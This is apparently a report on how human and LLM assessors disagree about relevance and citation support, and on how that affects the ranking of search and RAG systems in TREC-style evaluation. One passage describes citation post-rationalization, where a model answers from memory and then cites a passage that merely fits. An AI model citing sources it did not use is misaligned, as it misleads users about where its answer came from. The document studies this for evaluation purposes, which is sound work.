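# Assessor disagreement on relevance and its effect on evaluating grounded AI answers

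## What are assessors asked to judge, and how is their agreement measured?

Information retrieval is the study of systems that find documents in response to a request. To find out which of two search systems is better, a person called an assessor has to read the documents they returned and decide which are relevant. Two assessors given the same request and the same documents will usually mark partly different ones as relevant.

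Disagreement about relevance is about as old as the field of information retrieval. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes Gull's 1956 comparison of two library catalogues. Two groups searched 15,000 catalogue entries for 98 requests, and each group decided for itself what counted as relevant. Their decisions differed quite a lot because one group read the requests more liberally. Since the 1960s, researchers have also asked whether such disagreement changes which system performs best in an evaluation.

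That question now matters outside search, because many AI systems retrieve documents, write an answer from them and cite them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone evaluating such a grounded answer has to decide whether a cited passage contains the information in the sentence that cites it, or whether the retrieved evidence confirms or refutes a statement. These judgments are much like relevance judgments, and people disagree about them too. Increasingly, the labels come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assign the labels an assessor would.

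### How a test collection works

The standard tool for comparing search systems is the test collection. It consists of documents, topics (each one an information need) and relevance judgments, which are labels that record which documents are relevant to which topic. Researchers build a collection once and reuse it for years.

Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield collection of the early 1960s, with 1,400 paper abstracts and 221 questions, became the model for later test collections. Researchers who had recently published papers wrote the questions and rated the references in their own papers for relevance on a scale of 1 to 5. Cleverdon's students then checked every document against every question and asked the researchers about anything they had missed. That is impossible with a million documents, so TREC, the evaluation exercise that the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992, works from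 a sample. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes the procedure.

A classic TREC topic gives the assessor a short title, a one-sentence description and a narrative that explains what counts as relevant. Topic 200 is titled "Impact of foreign textile imports on U.S. textile industry", and its narrative specifies that dyeing, weaving and textile research all belong to the industry and that the impact may be good or bad. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) points out that newer collections often give the assessor only a short query, which leaves more to interpretation.

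Research groups then run their systems on the topics and send back the results. A run is one system's complete output for all topics, and in the classic format it contains up to 1,000 ranked documents per topic. NIST takes the top documents from many runs, often the first 100, and merges them into a pool. The assessor reads only the pool. In the classic procedure, the documents are sorted by identifier so that the assessor can't see which ones a system ranked first. Early TREC assessors chose between two labels and called a document relevant if any part of it was relevant. Today's assessors mostly use grades.

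Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. Zobel tested the effect of this rule on early collections by recomputing each run's score without the relevant documents that no other run had found. On the TREC-5 collection, including those documents raised a run's score by only 0.5 percent on average and by 3.5 percent at most. But pools that are shallow for the size of the collection do cause bias. Gaps in the judgments are a separate problem from disagreement about documents that assessors read, and this section covers only the disagreement.

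One assessor normally judges a whole topic, and TREC's organisers tried to assign each topic to the person who wrote it. This keeps costs low and applies one person's idea of the information need to every document. A recent TREC task covered documents in several languages, and no single assessor could read them all, so topics were split between assessors. Soboroff and Awad note that this added noise, since three people cannot think exactly alike.

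The evaluator then uses the relevance labels to score each run. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Average precision combines them. To calculate it, the evaluator adds up the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for any the system missed, and divides by the number of relevant documents for the topic. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system puts two of them at ranks 1 and 3 and misses the third. Precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 = 0.56. For graded labels, the usual measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit for highly relevant documents and for placing them near the top. The evaluator averages each run's scores over all topics with equal weight and sorts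 the runs by the result.

If another assessor rejects the document at rank 3, the same output scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50, even though the system has not changed. This is why Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, treats the absolute score as meaningless and the comparison between systems as what a test collection really provides. On that view, a difference between assessors matters only if it changes how the systems compare.

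### Four questions about one citation

Assessing a grounded answer involves several separate judgments. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give a simple example. Asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article on him: "Ledger played the Joker in Christopher Nolan's 2008 film". An assessor can ask four questions about this citation.

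Assessors judge whether the passage is relevant to the request, as they traditionally have for test collections. They need only the request and the passage, so the answer's wording does not affect this judgment.

An assessor judging support decides whether the passage backs up the sentence, without considering the request. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this judgment into a framework for human evaluation called "Attributable to Identified Sources". *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes the three grades TREC uses. Full support means that the passage backs up all of the information in the sentence, partial support that it backs up some of it, and no support that it backs up none of it. The instructions to the LLM judge include a test of whether it would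 be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence.

A passage can support a statement even if the model did not use it. A language model may well have learned about Heath Ledger in training, so it can generate the name without using the passage and then cite whichever passage fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and also had a causal influence on it, so support alone does not establish faithfulness.

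TREC's assessors decide whether a cited document is relevant and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. They do not check whether the sentence is true, and a supported sentence can still be false if it repeats a mistake in its source. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that this method catches only some fabrications.

Variations on the Joker example, most of them invented, show the four answers coming apart.

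| What the answer states, and what it cites | Relevant? | Support | Used? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger plays the Joker; cites the Ledger article, where the model found the name | yes | full | yes | yes |
| The same sentence and citation, but the model wrote the name from memory | yes | full | no | yes |
| Ledger plays the Joker and won an Oscar for it; cites a passage without the Oscar | yes | partial | perhaps | yes |
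| Jack Nicholson plays the Joker in this film; cites the Ledger article | yes | none | no | no |
| Ledger plays the Joker; cites the plot summary of a Batman cartoon | no | none | no | yes |
| Ledger played the Joker in a 2006 film; cites a page with that wrong date, which the model copied | yes | full | yes | no |

The top two rows look identical on the screen, so an assessor who works only from the answer and its sources cannot fill in the "Used?" column. That requires an experiment on the model. Khan and Bhuyan appended four words of the model's own answer to the cartoon summary and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

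Several evaluation tools have a score named "faithfulness" that measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer. In this report, "support" refers to that property, and "citation faithfulness" always refers to whether the answer in fact came from the source it cites.

### Agreement on single labels

Suppose two assessors, Anna and Ben, judge the same 100 documents for one topic.

| | Ben: relevant | Ben: not relevant | Total |
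|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: relevant | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Anna: not relevant | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They give the same label to 80 documents, so their raw agreement is 0.80. That figure flatters them, because most of it comes from documents that neither found interesting. Retrieval researchers have often preferred overlap:

overlap = documents both call relevant / documents at least one calls relevant

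Here it is 20 / (20 + 15 + 5) = 0.50. Of all the documents that either of them wanted, they share half.

Cohen's kappa keeps all four cells of the table and corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rate. Anna calls 35 percent of documents relevant and Ben 25 percent. By chance, both would say "relevant" in 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 of cases and "not relevant" in 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875, for a total of 0.575. Their observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Some authors estimate chance agreement from the pooled rates of both assessors, which gives a kappa of 0.52 here.

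The choice of documents affects each of these figures differently. If the pool gains 900 obviously useless documents that Anna and Ben both reject, raw agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.98 and kappa from 0.53 to 0.66, while overlap stays at 0.50. The two still disagree on every document they disagreed on before. So an agreement figure from one study does not transfer to another whose pool had a different mix of documents.

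There is also no settled scale for what counts as good agreement. As a rule of thumb, Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance* treats a kappa above 0.8 as good, one between 0.67 and 0.8 as fair, and anything lower as a dubious basis for an evaluation. The Landis–Koch scale, also common, labels everything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", including values such as 0.65 that the first rule treats as dubious.

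Variants of kappa cover other set-ups. Weighted kappa is for grades. With three levels of support and the usual linear weights, "full" against "partial" gets half credit and "full" against "none" gets no credit. Fleiss' kappa is for more than two assessors. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, for example, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854 for three reviewers of 750 answers, alongside Cohen's kappa for each pair of reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of assessors and also handles grades and missing labels, so it is useful when some assessors did not judge every item.

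### When nearly every label is the same

Kappa behaves strangely when one label dominates, and in the evaluation of citations one label often does. A decent system produces mostly supported sentences.

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *ragR*. Their software builds grounded-answer systems and scores them with an LLM judge, and they checked the judge by having two people label the same items. In one batch, the annotators decided whether the retrieved text supported each of 30 statements from reference answers about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. One annotator accepted all 30 and the other accepted 29, so kappa was 0 even though they agreed on 29 of the 30 statements.

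The arithmetic is correct. Observed agreement is 29/30. Chance agreement is 1 × 29/30 for "supported" plus 0 × 1/30 for "not supported", which is also 29/30. Kappa's numerator is the difference between the two, so it is 0, as it is whenever one assessor uses a single label throughout, whatever the other does. If the second annotator had rejected 15 of the 30 statements, kappa would still have been 0. If both had accepted everything, kappa would have been 0/0, which is undefined.

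Even in less extreme cases, a few items can decide the result. If two annotators each reject exactly one of 30 statements, and it is the same one, kappa is 1. If they reject different ones, they disagree on only two statements, but kappa drops to −0.03 because their observed agreement of 28/30 is slightly below chance agreement. Kappa changes this much because it is divided by the difference between 1 and chance agreement, which is very small here.

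One response is to estimate chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1, which Rehman and colleagues report next to kappa, has the same form as kappa, but its chance term shrinks as one label becomes dominant. With two labels, the term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. For the *Alice* statements, π is 0.983, chance agreement is 0.033, and AC1 is 0.966, nearly the same as the raw agreement of 0.967.

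But AC1 can be high even when a judge fails to identify unsupported statements. Rehman and colleagues also compared their LLM judge with the annotators on 175 statements from generated answers about a social media policy brief. Raw agreement averaged 93.1 percent and AC1 was 0.926, while kappa was −0.010. The annotators had agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.615 on the same statements, so lopsided labels alone cannot explain the judge's low kappa. The judge and the annotators hardly ever marked the same statements as unsupported, and finding those statements is the whole task for someone looking for bad citations. A judge that always answered "supported" would reach an AC1 of about 0.95 against a person who rejects one statement in twenty.

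It seems better to report agreement separately for each label. Positive agreement is 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of items both assessors accept and d is the number on which they disagree. Negative agreement uses the same formula, with a replaced by the number of items both reject. For the *Alice* statements, positive agreement is 58/59 = 0.98 and negative agreement is 0. Both figures are informative, and including the counts lets readers see that the 0 comes from a single statement.

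Dong, Loh and Mondry (2005), in *Relevance similarity*, calculated positive and negative agreement between pairs of volunteers who judged 132 summaries of medical research, most of them relevant. Positive agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 and negative agreement from 0.15 to 0.82. Dong and colleagues thought these figures added nothing to kappa, but the figures do show that some pairs agreed well on which summaries were relevant and hardly at all on which were not.

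### Agreement on the order of systems

Everything so far concerns single labels. A test collection exists to put systems in order, and for that there is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For example, five systems might rank V, W, X, Y, Z when scored with Anna's labels and V, X, Y, W, Z when scored with Ben's. Of the ten pairs of systems, two are reversed (W with X and W with Y) and eight keep the same order, so Kendall's tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

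Following a convention that goes back to Voorhees, *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a Brazilian test collection with fifteen search systems, treats rankings as equivalent when tau is 0.9 or more and as noticeably different when it is below 0.8. The number of reversed pairs that the 0.9 threshold allows depends on the number of systems. With five systems, swapping two neighbours lowers tau to 0.8, so only identical rankings count as equivalent. With fifteen systems there are 105 pairs, and rankings that differ on five of them still count as equivalent. In *NormasTCU*, one human annotator's labels moved the third-placed system down to ninth, which reverses six pairs and by itself lowers tau below 0.9.

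Tau also penalizes a swap at the bottom of the ranking as much as one at the top, although readers usually care more about the top. Some studies, including *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), therefore add rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top-ranked systems.

The level of agreement on labels does not determine whether tau is high. For example, three systems, P, Q and R, each return ten documents for one topic, with no document in common. Each system's score is the number of relevant documents it returns. Anna, Ben and a third assessor, Cleo, each judge all 30 documents.

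| Assessor | P | Q | R | Overlap with Anna | Kappa with Anna | Tau with Anna's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 6 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Cleo | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Ben is strict and rejects half of the documents Anna accepted from each system, so every score falls by half and the ranking stays the same. Cleo agrees with Anna on 27 of 30 documents, but the three that Cleo rejects all came from P, so P loses first place. The amount of disagreement affects the ranking less than whether it is spread evenly across the systems or concentrated on one.

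Real evaluations also show that assessors can disagree on many labels and still rank systems similarly. Thakur and colleagues had people and an LLM judge label support for the answers of 45 runs. Where people worked from scratch, they and the LLM gave the same grade in 56 percent of cases, yet tau between the resulting rankings of runs was above 0.79. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern for relevance, where system orderings are fairly robust even though labels can differ drastically. It treats agreement on labels as the better guide to the quality of a judge, human or machine. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) distinguishes agreement on labels from the scores those labels produce, and both from the resulting order of systems.

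Which of these figures matters depends on how the evaluation will be used. A team choosing between two search engines needs to know which ranks higher, and can tolerate considerable disagreement over individual labels. A reader checking whether one citation supports the claim in an answer has only a single label to rely on. No averaging over topics can offset an odd judgment in that case, and a tau of 0.9 between system rankings doesn't show whether the label is right.

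## How much do people disagree about relevance, and why?

When two people judge the same documents for the same request, they usually agree on 30 to 50 percent of the documents that at least one of them calls relevant. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) reviewed almost every study that had measured this overlap. The percentages depend heavily on who judged, what they read and how the researchers counted agreement, so a single percentage means little without those details.

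### What the studies measured

In Gull's 1956 study, which compared two systems for indexing the same documents, two groups judged which documents were relevant. Their agreement was only 30.9 percent, even after each group had reviewed the documents the other had accepted and some opinions had changed.

Lesk and Salton (1968) had eight students or librarians write 48 requests, six each. Each person judged 1,268 abstracts on library and information science, first for their own requests and then for six written by someone else. Burgin (1992) used 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis and 100 questions. The labels came from the questions' author, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer.

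*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) compares assessors' judgments on two TREC collections. For TREC-4, the assessor who wrote each topic judged the pool. Two other TREC assessors then re-judged up to 200 documents that the first had marked relevant and up to 200 that the first had marked not relevant. According to NIST's slides on the experiment, there were 14 assessors. For TREC-6, Voorhees compared the official labels with those of a University of Waterloo team, which had judged more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry.

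| Study | Whose labels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | author of the request and one other person | about 0.30 |
| Burgin | all four sources | 0.40 |
| Voorhees, TREC-4 | topic author and first extra assessor | 0.42 |
| Voorhees, TREC-4 | topic author and second extra assessor | 0.49 |
| Voorhees, TREC-4 | all three | 0.30 |
| Voorhees, TREC-6 | TREC assessor and Waterloo team | 0.33 |

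Later papers quote different numbers for Voorhees partly because the study reports several. The figures of 0.42 and 0.49 are for pairs of assessors. With three assessors the figure drops to 0.30, because all three must judge a document relevant. Parry and colleagues list 0.36 for Voorhees, which matches none of these figures, and don't show how they derived it. Elsewhere they write "around 0.4". They also list 0.49 for Burgin, while Saracevic gives 40 percent.

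Even the pairwise TREC-4 figures are probably too high. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the re-judged sample held 91 percent of the documents the topic author had accepted but only 14 percent of those the author had rejected, so the sample missed most of the documents that only the extra assessor would have accepted. Extrapolating to the whole pool lowers the overlap figures from 0.42 to 0.295 and from 0.49 to 0.35. About one third is therefore a better estimate of the overlap between two TREC assessors who both read the whole pool.

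Disagreement on a single topic can be far higher than average. A course blog, *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), quotes Voorhees on topic 219, for which the first assessor judged 133 documents relevant. One of the two extra assessors rejected 78 of them, and the other rejected all 133.

Agreement can also be lower in legal discovery, where reviewers search a company's files for documents it must hand over in a lawsuit. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, Roitblat and colleagues (2010) found less agreement there than Voorhees found at TREC.

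Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's exercise on a modern collection, TREC Deep Learning 2019. Its 43 topics are short queries from Bing's logs, its documents are passages of about 30 words, and its labels have four grades, from non-relevant to perfectly relevant. Eight retrieval academics worked in four pairs, so each topic got two new assessors. They re-judged every passage that the original assessor had graded above non-relevant, and a sample of the rest. They knew the official definitions of the grades but not the original assessor's grades.

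Parry and colleagues found poor agreement when assessors used four relevance grades. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 across the four groups with the original assessor included, and from 0.19 to 0.27 between the two new assessors alone. Merging the grades into "relevant" and "not relevant" raised these ranges to 0.28–0.31 and 0.34–0.47. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the degree of relevance, but assessors still often disagreed about whether a passage was relevant at all.

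Parry and colleagues also report an overlap of 0.45 to 0.48 using two relevance labels and including the original assessor, which they consider similar to Voorhees's result. But they define overlap as common judgments divided by all judgments. If common judgments include agreement that a document is not relevant, the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Different readings of the request

Some of the 2019 queries have more than one meaning. Parry and colleagues' assessors struggled with "dog day afternoon meaning", which could be about the phrase or the film *Dog Day Afternoon*. A passage explaining the film's plot is useful only if the query is about the film.

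"Is cdg airport in main paris" looks easier, and both new assessors interpreted it as a question about how far Charles de Gaulle airport is from Paris. Both reserved the top grade for passages that gave the distance or travel time concisely, but they disagreed about the lower grades. One gave some credit to passages that said only that the airport was near Paris, while the other rejected most of the pool for lacking travel details. Fleiss' kappa for this topic was 0.08, so two people can agree on the ideal answer and still disagree on most of the documents.

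Parry and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of interpretation. After asking the assessors to write down what they took each query to mean, they chose three topics, one each with low, median and high agreement. They split the assessors into two groups, gave each group a fixed narrative and had both judge the same passages. Cohen's kappa was 24 percent higher for the median-agreement topic than for the low-agreement topic in one group, and 46 percent higher in the other. Between the median- and high-agreement topics, it fell by 8 percent in one group and rose by 19 percent in the other.

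Parry and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but the comparison is between different topics. A better test would compare the same topic with and without a narrative. The result suggests that the difficult query stayed difficult even after everyone in a group had received the same explanation, and Parry and colleagues conclude that the wording of the query is the greatest factor "regardless of the narrative applied". Three topics are too few to settle much either way.

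If ambiguous wording is the problem, the person with the information need ought to judge differently from everyone else. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* with 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield. The participants described real searches they wanted to do and what would count as relevant, then judged 15 web pages for each of their own requests and for other people's. Sixteen requests received labels from both their owner and five strangers.

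Owners and strangers gave the same label in 79 percent of cases, with an overlap of 0.61, well above the older figures. Fleiss' kappa was 0.545 for all six people and 0.526 for the strangers alone, so the strangers agreed with the owner about as well as they agreed with each other. The written criteria may have raised agreement. So may the factual questions, such as when the Vienna State Opera House was completed, which made up half of the requests. Agreement was 84 percent on these and 75 percent on open-ended requests.

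In interviews, participants described choosing between a literal and a broad reading of a request. For a request about the release dates of two films, one participant accepted a page that did not give the dates because it seemed useful to someone doing that search. Owners had the same problem with their own requests, and one wondered whether to judge as a person who knew what they were looking for or as a participant following the written description.

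Assessors can also interpret the same instructions differently. Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016), in *Assessors Agreement*, studied health queries that laypeople had written after seeing pictures or videos of symptoms. Assessors were supposed to judge whether a page supported the correct diagnosis. Paid medical students did so, while unpaid medical students tended to judge whether the page matched the words of the query. On a scale from 0 to 2, the unpaid students' average grades were around 0.5, compared with 0.02 to 0.38 for the paid students on the same topics. The unpaid students also had no training and little time, so haste may account for part of the difference.

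### Different strictness

Assessors who interpret a request the same way may still disagree about how much relevant material a document must contain to count as relevant. TREC's generous rule required only one pertinent sentence, according to *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (2002).

In *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, Sormunen (2002) had nine master's students re-judge 5,271 documents for 38 topics from TREC-7 and TREC-8, using a stricter rule and a four-point scale. They rejected 25 percent of the documents that TREC had called relevant and rated another 36 percent as only marginally relevant, but they accepted just 1 percent of the documents that TREC had rejected. A higher threshold would produce this one-sided pattern, which careless labelling normally would not.

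Two of Palotti and colleagues' paid assessors disagreed about how to grade pages on differential diagnosis, which means telling a condition apart from others with similar symptoms. One gave these pages no credit, while the other graded them somewhat relevant. On the three queries they shared, their average grades were 0.01 and 0.27.

Assessors have more boundaries to disagree about when the relevance scale has more grades. In a pilot with ten topics, Parry and colleagues found that the original assessors gave the top grade to 1.5 percent of passages, while new assessors gave it to 11.8 percent. The new assessors were unsure what separated a relevant text from a highly relevant one.

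In their main study, Parry and colleagues found, as earlier researchers had, that second assessors often lower the grades. This does not show that second assessors are stricter by nature, because most of the passages they re-judged had received a grade above zero from the original assessor, which left much more room for grades to fall than to rise. In the TREC-4 estimate for the whole pool, the two extra assessors were more lenient than the topic authors, accepting 9.0 and 12.6 percent of the documents compared with 8.2 percent.

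### Subject knowledge and missing context

Experts seem to agree with one another more often than non-experts do. Saracevic describes a 1967 experiment in which Rees and Schultz asked 153 people to judge 16 documents for a diabetes research project. Agreement within the groups was 40 and 44 percent for medical librarians, 50 percent for medical students and 56 and 58 percent for medical experts. In the same year, Cuadra and Katter compared four levels of training in psychology and found a weaker pattern. The correlation between judges was 0.41 at the two lowest levels, 0.49 at the next and 0.44 at the highest.

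Wakeling and colleagues found that strangers who knew more about the topic, or were more interested in it, did not agree with the owner more often. Owners rated their knowledge of the topic at 5.3 out of 7 on average and strangers at 2.1. Few strangers claimed much knowledge, which made a link hard to detect. They also cite a study of legal search by Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss in which people without legal expertise produced better judgments than experts.

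Agreement among experts does not by itself make their labels more accurate, because people with the same training may share a convention about what matters. Someone without that training may need something else. Saracevic expects experts to be more consistent and stricter, but presents this as a hypothesis because the studies used such different methods.

Assessors sometimes disagree because a passage lacks context. For the query "do goldfish grow", some passages in Parry and colleagues' collection referred to the fish only as "it" or "they". An assessor who inferred the subject could give such a passage the top grade, while others rejected them because the text didn't stand on its own. Missing context explains some of the nine cases in which the original assessor called a passage non-relevant and a new one called it perfectly relevant. Assessors from outside the United States also had trouble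 with topics that assumed knowledge of the country.

Showing people more text does not reliably make them more consistent. In 1964, Resnick and Savage had 46 technical professionals judge 34 reports and patent disclosures for relevance to their own interests twice, a month apart. Saracevic reports 70 percent agreement between the two rounds for those who saw only citations and 54 percent for those who had the full documents.

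### Slips and drift

The Resnick and Savage result shows that one person can judge relevance inconsistently. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, looked for this inconsistency in existing TREC labels by comparing the labels an assessor gave to nearly identical documents. Newswires often repeat a story and websites often mirror each other, so an assessor may happen to judge almost the same text twice for one topic.

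Scholer and colleagues found these pairs with a text-similarity score and checked samples by hand; about 3 percent were not duplicates. They kept only pairs in which the assessor had judged at least one copy relevant. With two labels, assessors contradicted themselves on 15 to 19 percent of the pairs, depending on the collection. With three labels, they did so on 24 percent of the pairs in GOV2, a large collection of web pages.

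Most contradictions were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", which accounted for 82 and 72 percent of the inconsistent pairs on the two web collections. Contradictions were also concentrated in certain topics. About a quarter of the web topics that Scholer and colleagues could test had significantly more contradictions than chance would produce. Long topic descriptions made little difference. The first 100 TREC topics averaged 60 words, compared with 20 to 30 for later ones, and still had contradictions on 13 percent of the pairs.

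Because TREC's files preserve the order of judging, Scholer and colleagues could also check whether assessors' standards drifted. On TREC-6, duplicates given different labels were judged 133 documents apart on average, compared with 32 for duplicates given the same label. The two web collections showed the same effect, but the difference was not statistically significant on the other news collections. An assessor's standard may shift during a long session, perhaps partly because of the documents judged in between. Scholer and colleagues found that earlier decisions on similar documents influenced later ones. A simpler possibility is that assessors remember a recent text and repeat the label they gave it.

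### Error or legitimate difference?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this variation. Voorhees calls relevance "highly subjective" and treats variation between assessors, and within one assessor over time, as inherent to it. Parry and colleagues describe alternative sets of labels as "equally correct". On this view, the airport passage has no true label, because two travellers could reasonably want different things from it.

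In legal discovery, Grossman and Cormack (2011) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The TREC Legal Track had detailed written guidelines and a topic authority who made the final decision on relevance, and participants could appeal against an assessor's label. Grossman and Cormack re-examined the appealed labels and concluded that the great majority of errors were inarguable failures to follow the guidelines. But *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* notes that this sample was biased. Participants appealed only when they believed the assessor was plainly wrong, so the sample was unlikely to include labels that reasonable people could dispute.

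These positions are partly about different tasks. If one person has the authority to define relevance, a label that differs from that person's decision is an error, but no one has that authority for a three-word web query. Scholer and colleagues point out that even a topic authority may change their mind.

The duplicates allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement could come from slips. Since Scholer and colleagues counted only pairs with at least one accepted copy, the share of consistent pairs is the assessor's overlap with themselves. For TREC-6, this is 228 out of 273, or 0.84. Two people with identical views and the same tendency to slip should also overlap at about 0.84, but the TREC and Waterloo assessors overlapped at only 0.33 on that collection. Slips therefore leave much of the disagreement to be explained by different readings and different strictness.

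The estimate probably overstates how consistent the assessors were, because duplicates often came close together and people may have remembered their first answer. When Resnick and Savage's professionals judged full documents again after a month, they gave the same judgment only 54 percent of the time. If that percentage is comparable to overlap, which is uncertain, the gap is much smaller. The Waterloo team also used a middle grade that Voorhees counted as not relevant, so part of the disagreement on TREC-6 comes from converting between scales.

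In Wakeling and colleagues' data, the majority vote of five strangers matched the owner on 79 percent of pages, no better than a single stranger did on average. If the strangers had understood each request perfectly and merely slipped, independently of one another, on 21 percent of the pages, the majority would have matched the owner on about 93 percent. Disagreement was therefore concentrated on particular pages. The vote alone doesn't show why. The strangers may have shared a reading there that the owner did not, or those pages may have been so borderline that everyone was nearly guessing.

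A better test would have each assessor judge the same documents again after several weeks, without seeing the earlier labels, to measure how much one person's judgments change. Assessors who still disagreed with each other could then exchange reasons. An assessor who withdraws a label after being told "the date is in the last paragraph" had made a mistake, but one who reads that paragraph and still defends the label probably understands the request differently. Gull's two groups had something like this exchange in 1956 and still disagreed widely, but each had developed one of the competing indexing systems and so had a reason not to concede.

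## When do system rankings survive disagreement?

System rankings on the classic TREC collections mostly survived a change of assessor, even though two assessors often share only a third to a half of the documents they call relevant. A new assessor changed every system's score but reversed the order of only about 3 percent of system pairs. This result is a large part of the case for using only one assessor per topic. It holds under certain conditions, which some newer evaluations do not clearly meet.

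### Voorhees's experiment

Voorhees started from the TREC-4 judgments described above, which included three sets for each of 49 topics, and dropped topic 214. One of the extra assessors had found nothing relevant for that topic, so computing average precision would have required dividing by zero.

TREC could have given any of the remaining 48 topics to any of the three assessors. Voorhees therefore built alternative judgment sets by choosing one of the three separately for each topic. One set might use the judgments of the topic's author for topic 201, the second extra assessor for topic 202 and the first for topic 203. There are 3^48 possible combinations, or about 8 × 10^22, so Voorhees used a random sample. According to the class notes in *26 sep voorhees variations in relevance* (2013), the sample had 100,000 sets, plus three "distinguished" sets, presumably those that use the same source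 of labels for every topic.

Voorhees then scored every run under every judgment set. NIST's *Experiment*, a slide from Voorhees's talk on the study, gives the measure as mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the topics. Each judgment set produced one ranking of the runs, and Voorhees compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The mean tau was 0.938, according to another slide, NIST's *Consistency*. TREC-4 had 33 runs on the full collection, which makes 528 pairs of runs, so two rankings typically ordered about 16 pairs differently.

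Voorhees also tried group opinions, counting a document as relevant either if any assessor accepted it or only if all of them did. The correlations were similarly high for both versions, and for other measures, sets of queries and types of assessor. Tau ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 across the comparisons on TREC-4 and TREC-6, which probably explains why Parry and colleagues list 0.890 for the study while most other papers quote 0.938.

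Tau summarises the whole ranking, but a researcher usually wants to know about two particular systems. For this Voorhees estimated the probability of a swap:

swap probability = (judgment sets in which the less frequent winner comes first) / (all judgment sets)

If system X beats system Y under 97,000 of 100,000 judgment sets, the swap probability is 0.03. Its maximum is 0.5, where each system wins under half of the judgment sets and the choice of assessors decides which ranks higher. Plotting swap probability against the difference in score between systems shows how large that difference must be before a change of assessors is unlikely to reverse the ranking.

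In earlier experiments, Lesk and Salton found that three configurations of a search engine ranked in the same order whichever judgments they used, and Cleverdon and Burgin got similar results on other collections. But three configurations make only three pairs, so Lesk and Salton's test was unlikely to reveal a problem that affects 3 percent of pairs. Trotman and Jenkinson (2007) instead divided each topic's documents among several assessors. The resulting rankings had a mean Spearman correlation, another measure of similarity between rankings, of 0.986 with those from a single assessor.

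The TREC-4 figure may be somewhat too favourable because the extra assessors saw only a sample of the pool. Three people who each read the whole pool would have produced judgment sets that differed more.

### Why the order holds

Averaging over topics explains part of the stability. One assessor's reading of the topic on textile imports may happen to favour a system, while another assessor's reading of the next topic hurts it. Over 48 topics these effects partly cancel, provided they are unrelated.

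A second explanation, from Lesk and Salton, is that people disagree mostly about borderline documents. Their judges differed largely over documents the search engine had ranked low. Documents at the top tended to resemble the request closely and were easier to judge. Since most measures give the top ranks the most weight, a dispute about the document at rank 80 hardly affects the score.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* examined this pattern on the TREC-4 and TREC-6 collections. It combined each document's ranks across all runs into one number, then used logistic regression to predict the second assessor's label from that number and the first assessor's label. On TREC-4, when the first assessor had labeled a document "relevant", the second was almost certain to agree if the runs had ranked it high, but about equally likely to agree or disagree if they had ranked it low.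 This fits Lesk and Salton's explanation.

Rejected documents showed a different pattern. Second assessors nearly always confirmed the rejection of low-ranked documents, but they were very likely to accept a high-ranked document that the first assessor had rejected. Such high-ranked documents are rare, but their labels affect the score most.

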